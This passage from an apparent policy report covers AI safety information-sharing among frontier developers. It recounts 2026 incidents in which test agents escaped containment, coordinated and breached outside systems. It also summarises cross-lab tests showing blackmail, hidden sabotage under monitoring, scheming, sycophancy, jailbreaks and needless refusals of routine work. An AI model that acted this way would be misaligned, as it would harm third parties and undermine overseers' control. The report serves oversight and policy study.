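There is little independent evidence on how well this sharing works. In the Hindustan Times report on distillation, OpenAI confirmed its part, while Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment. The report is good evidence that companies use the channel, but not that using it makes models safer. In July the safety non-profit FAR.AI found that leading developers' safeguards were very uneven, including between FMF members, even though its attacks combined techniques that anyone could look up, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). Access to information was therefore not the only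 obstacle, and a company that hasn't yet blocked publicly known attacks will gain little from hearing about secret ones.

### The planned extension to other companies

In February 2026 the FMF announced plans to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still "working to expand" the arrangement to them and was exploring exchanges with governments. It had not announced a trial by September and did not mention one in its news about the rating framework that autumn. A trial may have begun without an announcement, since the FMF would not have to name participating companies.

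Extending information sharing to more developers would close a gap, because an attacker stopped by one company's safeguards can try another company's model. xAI is the clearest candidate, as a major American developer outside the FMF, but it would need staff who act on what they receive. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI's safety address a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a highly destructive chemical weapon. By August 2026 he had received only an automated reply.

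Each new participant also makes a leak more likely and gives the existing members another competitor to worry about. The FMF screens members for their safety records, but it has not said whether companies in the pilot would have to meet the same standard.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Felstead (2025) observed in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that very few details of the Frontier Model Forum's (FMF's) sharing arrangements were public. The FMF has since published the progress report and the list of covered uses. Its standing page on the subject, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists only those two documents and the original announcement. None of the three includes the number of reports members have sent or the time recipients take to respond. They also do not specify who inside each company may submit or receive a report, or mention any penalty for withholding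 one.

The last omission matters most. Since sharing is voluntary, a member may be free to stay silent about a weakness it knows its rivals have too. It might even gain from staying silent if a competitor's safeguard then failed in public. The main restraint is that other members may stop sharing with a company that never contributes, but this works only if they can tell it is withholding information.

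There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. A working jailbreak is dangerous until every affected company has repaired its model, so as few people as possible should know about it. Companies also fear lawsuits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a developer may avoid documenting its models' risks, because an injured person could later use the record to prove negligence. A message sent through the FMF creates such a record for both the sender and the recipient. If Marlow ignored Tern's warning and someone was hurt, the warning would show that Marlow had known about the danger.

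But secrecy also prevents outsiders from discovering that a member ignored a warning. The Frontier Model Forum told a workshop of the US standards institute NIST in May 2026 that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting. Officials would therefore hear of a shared weakness only from a company that had to report it or chose to. Many developers have voluntary channels to the US government, according to Meserole.

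In 2023, leading developers committed at the White House to work towards sharing information about risks and attempts to get round safeguards. Researchers have difficulty checking whether companies keep this promise. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) counts only information that a company gives to other companies beyond what it discloses publicly, so an assessor must look for public evidence of a private exchange.

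Software security has a system for keeping weaknesses secret until they can be repaired. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has collected reports of flaws and coordinated repairs among the affected companies. It publishes an advisory once the repair is available. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearing house for jailbreaks. It would warn all affected developers at once and later publish how many jailbreaks it had received, how serious they were and how long each developer took to fix them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and might win work from such a body, but CERT's long record makes the proposal credible.

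*AI Integrity* (2026), which concerns hidden tampering with AI models, instead recommends that the US Department of Homeland Security set up an information sharing and analysis centre, a body through which companies in an industry exchange news of attacks. The proposed centre would link frontier developers with data-centre operators and national security agencies. The government's AI Action Plan proposes a centre with the same name, but for critical industries that use AI rather than the companies that develop it. A new centre would go against Meserole's advice to build on existing channels, and companies might share less if security agencies took part.

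The FMF could answer much of the criticism without a new institution. For tests of biological risk, it has already proposed making some results public, sharing some only with trusted experts and keeping some private. It could likewise keep the jailbreaks reported through its own channel private but publish a yearly total of reports, the proportion that recipients reproduced and the typical time to repair. These figures would not reveal how to break a filter. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked it to publish how much members use the channel. With only six members, even a total might let a well-informed reader guess which company was slow, and a company that feared this might report less. Combining all the members' figures and publishing them a year late would reduce that risk.

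## What the AI agent breaches of 2026 showed about sharing between companies

Between April and July 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside organisations' computer systems during safety tests. All four companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) and had already signed its sharing agreement. Enough dates are now public for outsiders to trace how news of the breaches passed from one developer to another, which is rarely possible.

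The tests measured hacking skill. Evaluators gave a model a fictional target to break into, on a network they believed was closed off from the internet. In the runs described here, the model reached the internet and attacked a real target.

### When each company knew and whom it told

OpenAI published a technical report on its agents' breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share models and data. The dates for Anthropic come from its own account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The dates for Meta and Google come from press reports and are less exact.

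| Company | Breach | Company learned of it | Told those affected | Public heard | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** (Hugging Face) | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Hugging Face found the intrusion, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents |
| **Anthropic** (three organisations) | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July, though it had reached only two of the three by 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic, in a review of its test records |
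| **Meta** (one company) | May | Late July | No date given | 5 August | Irregular, a testing contractor, notified Meta |
| **Google** (three companies) | May | End of July | No date given | 18 September | Irregular notified Google |

Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement when it announced it publicly, but did not know who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. Now that both companies had evidence, they could compare it, find that it matched and work out what had happened without needing a forum.

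The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, so they depended on Anthropic to tell them. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Claude got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data.

Meta confirmed its case after The Information reported it (Fortune, 2026), and would not tell NPR (2026) more about what its model had done. Google stayed silent the longest. After the Wall Street Journal broke the story, Google said it had not felt obliged to disclose the breaches because its model, Gemini, had done no damage (The Irish Times, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*, 2026). It also said it had notified authorities and made sure the three companies Gemini had hacked knew (The Business Times, *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*).

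Breaches that cause no damage are still worth sharing between developers. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three cases once it identified the target as real. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 identified that it was attacking a real system and continued. Knowing why one model stopped and the other did not would have helped other safety teams.

The delays also misled outsiders. After Anthropic's announcement, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned clients that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. That was reasonable given what was public, but Irregular says it had told all the affected developers by the end of July, so Meta and Google probably already knew of their own cases.

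### The shared contractor

Irregular, an Israeli start-up, builds environments for testing AI models' hacking skills. These environments had live internet access, though the models and their developers had been led to expect none. On 18 September, Irregular confirmed that the breaches at all four companies in its tests were part of the same issue.

The Hugging Face breach was separate from the incidents in Irregular's tests, although several news reports conflated them. The Irish Times linked Irregular to the breach, and ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026) claimed that every incident revealed so far had involved the firm's environment. OpenAI's technical report says the Hugging Face test ran in OpenAI's own research environment, where agents overcame controls meant to contain them. ComplexDiscovery separately lists another OpenAI case that did occur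 in an Irregular test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also distinguished configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic from an agent at OpenAI that escaped on its own.

Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the breaches show a problem with managing a supplier, because they all came from one badly configured test environment. If four laboratories had separately lost control of their models, the breaches would instead be evidence of what models can do. This argument is mostly right, but it leaves out how differently the models behaved once they were online.

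The number of incidents is also unclear. In a review published in August, Irregular argued that the cases came from "a single evaluation scenario" and were not materially separate, regardless of how many outside parties they affected. Anthropic says its three incidents each involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared root cause "is not the same thing as a single incident". The count matters because reporting rules usually apply to each incident, so a company that counts seven break-ins as one has less to report.

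The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, set a better example that month. It had found 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its tests, where it had deliberately allowed internet access. It named the models, described each kind of incident, gave detection times and notified the people and platforms affected.

### How the warning spread

Anthropic says OpenAI's public disclosure prompted it to search its own records. It began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of the review. It examined 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six that had led to a breach. It then urged other laboratories to do the same kind of review.

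Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July. Anthropic says neither company knew until the review that the test machines were online. Irregular told the other developers within days. The warning therefore seems to have gone from OpenAI to Anthropic through a public post, from Anthropic to Irregular in private, and from Irregular to its other customers. The last step is an inference from the dates, since The Irish Times reports only that Irregular contacted Google after learning of the Hugging Face breach.

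On that reading, the news took about ten days to pass from OpenAI to Google. That is quick, and it depended on a supplier that happened to work for all the companies involved. News of a fault in one company's own test environment would not have reached the others this way.

Anthropic's account does not mention the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Members share through the FMF in confidence and would have little reason to describe the exchange in public, so the omission is no evidence that the channel went unused. Anthropic may have warned the other members through it on the same day that it called Irregular. The public record does establish that an open announcement was enough to start Anthropic's review.

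The FMF agreement may not have covered the faulty test environment. On a strict reading, a contractor's network connection is not a weakness in a model, a threat from an attacker or a dangerous capability, though lawyers could probably include it as something that affects a model's security. A warning to check whether tests at Irregular were online was perhaps the most useful message one safety team could have sent another that July. The FMF could remove any doubt by adding failures of testing and containment to the agreement's scope.

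### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before the breach. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a cyber evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and they shut it down. The leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not understand that the agents had been communicating. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the activity that led to the Hugging Face breach began the next day.

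OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. The FMF wants companies to share near misses like these voluntarily, but a forum can't circulate a warning sign until a company recognises it. The people who decided in July whether testing could resume were not those who had seen the agents' behaviour in May.

On 6 July, OpenAI shared part of what it found by reporting a flaw in the internal service to the software's maker, JFrog. Such reports are routine in computer security, but there was no equally obvious recipient for a report on the agents' behaviour. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said more generally in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that when a model uses access it should not have had, there may be no patch to issue and no vulnerability to list.

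A forum might still help with this problem by questioning its members regularly. If the FMF had required each member to answer a monthly question about unexpected agent behaviour in tests, someone at OpenAI would have had to collect the reports from May and June and read them together.

### Legal duties to report

Three sets of rules deal directly with incidents at frontier developers. One of them is not yet in force.

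| Law | Recipient | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California**, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since 1 January 2026 |
| **New York**, RAISE Act | An office within the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | From 1 January 2027 |
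| **European Union**, AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; an accompanying code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Since 2 August 2025 |

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law limits to events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless the developer was running a test designed to provoke the deception.

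None of the breaches is known to have injured anyone. In the Irregular cases, the models used an open connection and did not need to deceive their developers, so California's law probably required no report. The Hugging Face breach comes closer to requiring one because OpenAI's agents got around its controls, but lawyers could argue over whether they did so by deception. The state can also learn of such risks because the law requires large developers to regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models.

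The European code is broader. It gives a developer five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. Meta refused to sign the code, but the AI Act still binds it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* pointed out that the European rules may also not cover the model that did most of the work in that breach. The AI Act's duties fall on providers of models placed on the EU market, but OpenAI describes the main model as a research prototype that it never intended to release, and dangerous tests often involve such models.

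Other laws may apply to the break-ins themselves, including those on computer misuse and data protection. As of August, neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they had notified regulators, according to The Record.

### Whether near misses should stay voluntary

In May 2026, before any of these breaches became public, the Frontier Model Forum argued for keeping sharing separate from reporting. It feared that companies would otherwise share less, and that a large number of minor reports would hide the serious ones.

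Anthropic's review supports the point about volume. Only six of more than 141,000 runs had led to a breach, and agents probe the limits of their environments all the time. An authority notified of every odd run would need a large staff to find the six. Anthropic also published a frank account within a week of finding the breaches, although no incident law is known to have required this. It said it was following a "blameless postmortem culture", in which investigators look for causes without assigning fault. A threat of penalties might have made its lawyers more cautious.

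The other companies' record is worse for the FMF's case, because voluntary disclosure left the public unaware of the Google breaches for seven weeks and of Meta's until a journalist found out. In August 2026 the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a letter about Meta's breach that called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations, so that the country would not have to wait for "a more consequential incident". Business Today's *Now, Google Gemini becomes latest AI model to break out* reported that even Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has backed calls for agreed reporting standards for such events.

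The FMF is right that sharing an event with a rival should not make it reportable, but an event that would be reportable anyway should remain so after a company shares it. American aviation has separated confidential sharing from mandatory reporting for decades. Pilots can send confidential accounts of near misses to a NASA programme that removes their names, and the aviation regulator will usually waive penalties for unintentional violations reported this way. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and operators must notify federal accident investigators of an accident immediately.

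AI reporting rules could draw a similar line at the edge of the developer's own systems. If a model tries to get past a barrier and fails, or gets past it but stays inside the company, the developer could share the event voluntarily. If the model enters an outside organisation's system without permission, the developer would have to notify that organisation and an authority within a few days, and could send its analysis later. This rule would meet the FMF's demand for precise definitions, and would have covered the Hugging Face case and all the known Irregular cases. Its main weakness is that it would not have covered OpenAI's warnings of May and June. A duty to report those would require defining suspicious behaviour inside a test, which nobody has yet done well.

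### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations led by Nvidia, proposed a channel for near misses called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Infosecurity Magazine describes a draft under which a company would report a security incident or near miss in confidence, and any affected organisation would receive prompt notice. Participants would then analyse the failure together, examining the model's safeguards, tools and monitoring, the people in charge, and the suppliers.

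SAFE could publish its results as tests that other companies can run, rules for detecting the same failure, and recommended settings. Under the draft, its governance would be independent, and no single vendor could control the findings. SAFE would also respect existing legal and contractual duties, so it would not replace reports to authorities.

In the Irregular case, Anthropic could have filed a report on 24 July, and an analyst at SAFE would have seen at once that the fault lay with a supplier. Every company that used outside testers could then have received a checklist. Irregular's own customers heard within days anyway, so this would have saved them little time, but companies that used other contractors would have benefited more.

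SAFE is broader than the FMF because companies that run AI agents could contribute what they have seen, not only those that train frontier models. This breadth is also its main difficulty. Like the Partnership on AI, it would be too large and mixed a group for sharing secrets unless it limited access to the raw reports very strictly. Nvidia's position will also need watching, because it sells chips to most of the likely participants and has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the victim in the best-known case. When its backers announced SAFE, they were still inviting others to help write the guidelines, and the draft included no way to deal with a company that stays silent.

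### The AI threat fusion center

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposed a fusion center as a channel between frontier AI developers and the US government. In American usage, a fusion center is an office where several agencies pool intelligence and analyse it together. Hersman's version would include the developers in that work. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, published the article in War on the Rocks on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face announced the attack.

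Hersman argues that developers know what their models can do, while the government knows more about who is trying to obtain biological or other weapons, and how, but keeps much of this classified. In June, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were shut down over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow. Hersman calls the shutdown a "pickup game", in which officials and the company made up the rules as they went because they had no shared set of facts. A standing center would let them compare evidence routinely, before a crisis. She considers this most urgent for biology, which, unlike cybersecurity, has no established channel between government and industry.

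For the center to work, some company staff would need security clearances, and officials would have to turn secret intelligence into something a safety team could use. If officials warned that a particular group wanted help with a certain step in making a toxin, for instance, testers would know which requests to try on their models. A company could not get such a warning from the FMF, whose members can share only what they know themselves.

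The center focuses on deliberate misuse, so it would have done little about tests that went wrong inside the companies. If OpenAI had reported its May and June signals there, officials might have pressed it to stop testing, but OpenAI's own leaders had not yet connected those signals. Wider interest in sharing grew afterwards. On 27 August more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter asking governments to coordinate cyber defence and share intelligence, according to The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats*.

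Hersman admits that trust between the government and developers is low, partly because the June shutdown looked punitive and arbitrary. A safety team that finds a new jailbreak may well wonder whether the company will lose its product for reporting the jailbreak to the center. The center would need a firm rule on when officials may use a company's voluntary warning against it, and companies would have to believe that the government would follow the rule under pressure.

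## How developers test each other's models and agree on common evaluations

AI developers often run their own benchmarks on a rival's public model without asking. A cross-developer evaluation, a safety test that one developer runs on another's model, can test more if the rival cooperates, because the rival can switch off filters that would block the test. In summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in a pilot that appears to be the only such exchange whose results both sides have published.

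### The 2025 pilot

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison.

All the models were already on sale, and the testers used them through the public API, which lets other software send requests to a model. Both companies relaxed some safety filters outside the models. The findings therefore concern the models themselves and may not hold for ChatGPT or the Claude app, which can have further protections. OpenAI could read and quote Claude's reasoning, but Anthropic had to leave out any test that depended on reading the private reasoning of OpenAI's models.

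| Tester | Test | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Help with misuse | A Claude-based agent played users with harmful aims in about 1,250 long conversations | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily than o3 or the Claude models |
| **Anthropic** | Needless refusals | Scores from the same high-stakes scenarios | High scores in about 4% of o3's conversations and under 1% of Sonnet 4's |
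| **Anthropic** | Blackmail | Fictional scenarios that gave the model a motive and an opportunity | o3 blackmailed in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%, in a modified version of the test |
| **Anthropic** | Hidden sabotage | The model did an ordinary task and a secret harmful one while another model watched | Claude succeeded more often, mostly because it handled the test's tools better |
| **OpenAI** | Obeying the operator over the user | Users tried to extract a password that the model had orders to protect | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
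| **OpenAI** | Jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini |
| **OpenAI** | Factual accuracy | Questions about people and other facts, without web access | Claude refused up to 70% of questions; o3 gave more right answers and more wrong ones |
| **OpenAI** | Scheming | 13 scenarios that tempted the model to cheat or lie, each run 100 times | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, with almost no difference between the companies overall |

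Bowman and colleagues judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be aligned as well as Anthropic's models or better. They were more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which gave detailed help with bombs, drugs and terrorist attacks when the instructions encouraged it, often after a single direct request. Anthropic's Opus 4 did some of the same things but usually needed a more elaborate pretext. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In the worst cases, a model first urged a simulated user with apparent delusions to seek help, then began to encourage the delusions a few turns later. This was especially common with Opus 4 and GPT-4.1.

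Both companies warned against treating the figures as a ranking. Anthropic ran many of its tests in a text-only set-up that it had built for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of conversations. Some of OpenAI's tests were biased against its own models, because its testers had found the hardest prompts by attacking those models. A company that tests a rival with its existing tools may therefore be unfair to the rival or to itself, and the size of the bias is hard to determine.

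Automatic grading added more error. After rereading a large selection of apparent jailbreaks, OpenAI concluded that most of the gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models came from the grader, which often wrongly marked a polite change of subject as compliance. Anthropic's results also depended on the method. In its main test of misuse, o3 did better than Opus 4. A second Claude-based agent, which chose its own lines of attack in 50 runs per model, found no advantage for o3 over the Claude models.

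### What the companies did with the findings

Neither account mentions any duty to act on the other company's findings. No launch depended on them either, since the models were already public.

OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's criticisms matched its own existing research priorities, and pointed to improvements in GPT-5 on sycophancy and misuse. But GPT-5 came out in early August, about a month after the testing ended, and OpenAI does not claim that Anthropic's results shaped it. Anthropic reported significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic had also changed Claude's standing instructions to reduce sycophancy for many users. It does not attribute these changes to OpenAI's tests.

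The exchange had a clearer effect on the tests themselves. Anthropic learned of ways to improve its evaluations, and OpenAI re-examined some of its own. A rival's safety team is useful because it has spent years considering different ways a model could fail. OpenAI, for example, valued Anthropic's tests of unusual behaviour outside OpenAI's normal priorities, such as a model reporting its operator to the press.

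### The attempt at a second round

After the pilot, both companies planned to extend joint testing to sycophancy, bias and responses to mental-health crises, and hoped Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta would do similar work, according to iAfrica. No wider exercise has become public since.

OpenAI and Anthropic nearly reached a second agreement to test each other's models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* dated the talks to before the cybersecurity incidents of summer 2026. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reported that the proposed contract would have been legally binding. Each company would have received API access to the other's commercial models to look for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

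Rai described the negotiations as still under way in late September, but two days later *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan's article, on an investment site, relies on a podcast's summary of other reporting, so it is weak evidence that the companies abandoned the deal. Neither company appears to have announced a signed agreement.

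Even if the companies sign a contract, its reported terms would bind them only on access and data. The terms would not require a company to fix a weakness that its rival finds. The contract would also not cover unreleased models, such as the research prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach.

Anthropic had already doubted that such exchanges would become a large part of its work. Bowman and colleagues wrote that the exchanges take a lot of organising and often require skill with unfamiliar models. They suggested that publishing test materials could reach more developers, and Anthropic has released several of its own. Publishing materials requires no contract between rivals, but it doesn't give testers access to a company's models with the filters switched off.

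### How the Frontier Model Forum makes common practice

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) tries to make its members' methods more consistent without having them test each other's models. It publishes what the specialists in its working groups can agree on. Its issue briefs define terms and offer early recommendations, while its technical reports explain in more detail how different kinds of companies can implement a safety framework. Between April and August 2025, the FMF published four of these reports, on capability assessments, thresholds, safeguards and third-party assessments.

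The order of the biology papers listed by the Frontier Model Forum suggests how members built up an agreement. In December 2024 they classified biological safety tests by method and subject. Without that classification, two companies could both report a "virology test" when one had set a multiple-choice quiz and the other had watched students work in a laboratory. The March 2025 brief covered who should see the results. In May members addressed the level of capability that should concern a developer, and in July they addressed measures against misuse.

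The FMF has not described how it settles disagreements between members, but its papers probably contain what all six companies can accept. Titles that call the work preliminary and phrases such as "emerging consensus" leave members room to differ.

### The biosafety threshold of May 2025

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, published on 12 May 2025, describes a core threshold that the industry was beginning to agree on. The Frontier Model Forum defines it as the point where a model's biological capabilities "may require further assessments and/or enhanced safeguards". The brief also gives initial guidance on the evidence a company should use to decide whether a model has reached that point.

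That wording in the brief allows companies to respond to crossing the threshold in quite different ways. One could add a filter, while another could order more tests.

The frameworks that members used that spring were similar in substance. A model reached OpenAI's "High" threshold if it could meaningfully help novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) create known biological or chemical threats. It reached Anthropic's comparable threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Both companies were worried about a model that would let many more people do what only experts could do before.

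Companies could still reach different conclusions about the same model. OpenAI compared the model's help with what a novice could do using the tools available in 2021. A company that used today's search engines and free models as its baseline would find less added risk. Deciding what counts as "meaningful" or "significant" also takes judgement, and neither definition sets a test score for the threshold.

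### The three reporting tiers of March 2025

*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (18 March 2025) sorts information about biological tests into three groups. Companies would publish the first, share the second only within networks of trusted experts, and keep the third private. The Frontier Model Forum presents this as members' preliminary thinking and wants to balance openness against information hazards (knowledge that could help someone do harm) and attention hazards (publicity that leads would-be attackers to a method they might otherwise have overlooked).

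For example, a company that tests whether a model can help someone grow a virus might publish the test's purpose, the number of questions and the overall score. It could show the questions to biosecurity specialists, who would check that they measured something relevant. It would withhold any answer that solved a hard step in making a pathogen. Another company might assign these items to different tiers.

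The middle tier is the most useful for cooperation between safety teams. It gives a rival's testers the questions, the instructions that drew out the model's best performance and the mistakes the graders made. Testers can learn little from a published score because it is too vague, and they don't need the details of a dangerous recipe.

However, the company that ran the test also chooses the tier, so it could call an embarrassing result hazardous and withhold it. The FMF could reduce the temptation by asking members to publish a list of their tests, with each test's tier and the reason for it, and by having a few trusted specialists check the private items.

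### Shared datasets

Common definitions are easier to apply when companies also use the same test questions. The clearest example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the AI Safety Fund helped pay for. In April 2025, SecureBio and its partners reported that expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions in their own fields, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% and outperformed 94% of the experts.

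Those results are alarming, but they measure knowledge of how to solve laboratory problems. They are weaker evidence of what an attacker could do with a model, because a novice with a correct answer may still lack the equipment, materials or manual skill to use it.

The Frontier Model Forum's datasets for dual-use prompts are harder to design than a set of virology questions, because a dual-use prompt may have no right answer. Testers therefore also need the documents on good practice in model outputs that the Forum's *Progress Update* mentions alongside the datasets.

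Such a dataset should count needless refusals as well as dangerous answers. In the 2025 pilot, o3 repeatedly refused a simulated security engineer who had asked for routine work such as reviewing a requirements document. o3 would have scored well for this on a test that rewarded only refusals, despite being useless to the engineer.

Single prompts will also miss some dangers, because a user can begin with harmless questions and change the context a little at a time. In a paper of 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in practice, according to Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The FMF has not said whether its datasets include whole conversations.

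### Why the same score can lead to different decisions

Suppose Marlow and Tern, the hypothetical companies from earlier sections, each run the Virology Capabilities Test on a new model. Both models score 40%, well above the experts' average. Neither company disputes the test or the results.

Both then run the same small trial. In each trial, 20 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task with the model's help, and 20 others attempt it with only the internet. Six novices succeed with Marlow's model, and four succeed with only the internet. Tern gets the same numbers.

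Marlow's framework treats a model as having reached the threshold unless tests rule that out. A difference of two people in such a small trial is too little evidence to rule it out, so Marlow must strengthen its safeguards before launch. Tern's framework requires evidence that the model gives novices substantial help. The difference could easily be due to chance, so Tern decides that its model is below the threshold and launches it with ordinary protections.

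If Tern adopts Marlow's rule, both companies must protect their models, but they may still reach different decisions with the same score. Marlow may be able to launch, while Tern may have good reason not to. Marlow runs its model on its own servers, where it can filter requests and close the accounts of suspicious users. Tern had planned to let customers download its model. They could then remove any filter, and Tern could not take the model back.

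Companies have also used different standards of proof. In April 2025, OpenAI concluded that o3 had not reached its High threshold for biology. A month later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the comparable threshold, although it had not established this. The models and some of the evidence differed, so the two decisions are not a controlled comparison. But a company that acts when it cannot rule out danger will often act earlier than one that waits until it has confirmed the danger.

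Common tests are still worth having. If Marlow and Tern had used different tests, each could have blamed the other's method. Because they have the same results, they can see that they disagree about the burden of proof and which safeguards will hold. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI may try to narrow that disagreement by judging outside testers' results against common criteria, as reported in Dünya's *Yapay zekâ devleri yarışta rakip, kontrolde ortak*.

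### Testing by rivals and by government institutes

Government institutes can also test several companies' models with the same method. The two most active are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, and the UK's AI Security Institute.

The main advantage the US and UK AI safety institutes have over rival developers is that they can test models before release. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release. Both institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch that autumn. The 2025 pilot between Anthropic and OpenAI covered only models already on sale, so it could not have prevented a bad launch.

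The institutes' work has also led to documented repairs. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. The company had also let the UK institute examine unreleased versions of its biological safeguards. The repairs are stronger evidence of an effect on a product than either company gave for the pilot, although they are also self-reported.

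A company has less commercial reason to hide secrets from a government institute than from a competitor, because the institute doesn't sell a rival model. An engineer at a competing developer could study a model's answers to learn how to copy it. Officials can also use classified information about weapons and attackers when they design a test. But much of that work must remain secret, so outsiders may learn only that a test took place.

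Institutes also have conflicts of interest. A government may want its country's developers to succeed, may buy their products for its armed forces, or may use a safety finding to pressure a company. After the White House intervened in the release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, an American developer could reasonably worry about what officials would do with a bad result. The institutes also rely heavily on voluntary access, so they have some reason to stay on good terms with the companies they test.

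A company testing a rival's model gains if that model looks dangerous. The pilot kept this incentive in check because each company held the other's results and the two exchanged findings before publication to avoid misunderstandings. But the same arrangement could make both companies too lenient. Ehsan warns that two dominant developers certifying each other could raise barriers for smaller firms without making models much safer.

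Skill is harder to compare. Industry insiders doubt that CAISI has the expertise and money to examine the most complex models properly, according to ETV Bharat. Some may prefer a body that the industry controls, but better funding would be a sensible response whatever their motive. Private evaluators are another option, and OpenAI has agreed to give four of them access to unfinished models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is much more access than Anthropic received in 2025. But *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about such evaluators' independence and the science behind their tests.

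Government institutes are better placed than rival companies to test unreleased models, because companies can show them more at less risk, though rivals are more useful for criticising the tests because their safety teams routinely build similar ones. OpenAI concluded from the pilot that common testing software would make later exchanges easier, and named CAISI and the UK institute among the bodies best able to help with it. If an institute maintained this software, Anthropic's testers could run their newest scenarios on an OpenAI model without first rebuilding them, and there would be fewer of the errors that made the 2025 results hard to compare.

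## Who decides inside each company, and where a forum's work enters

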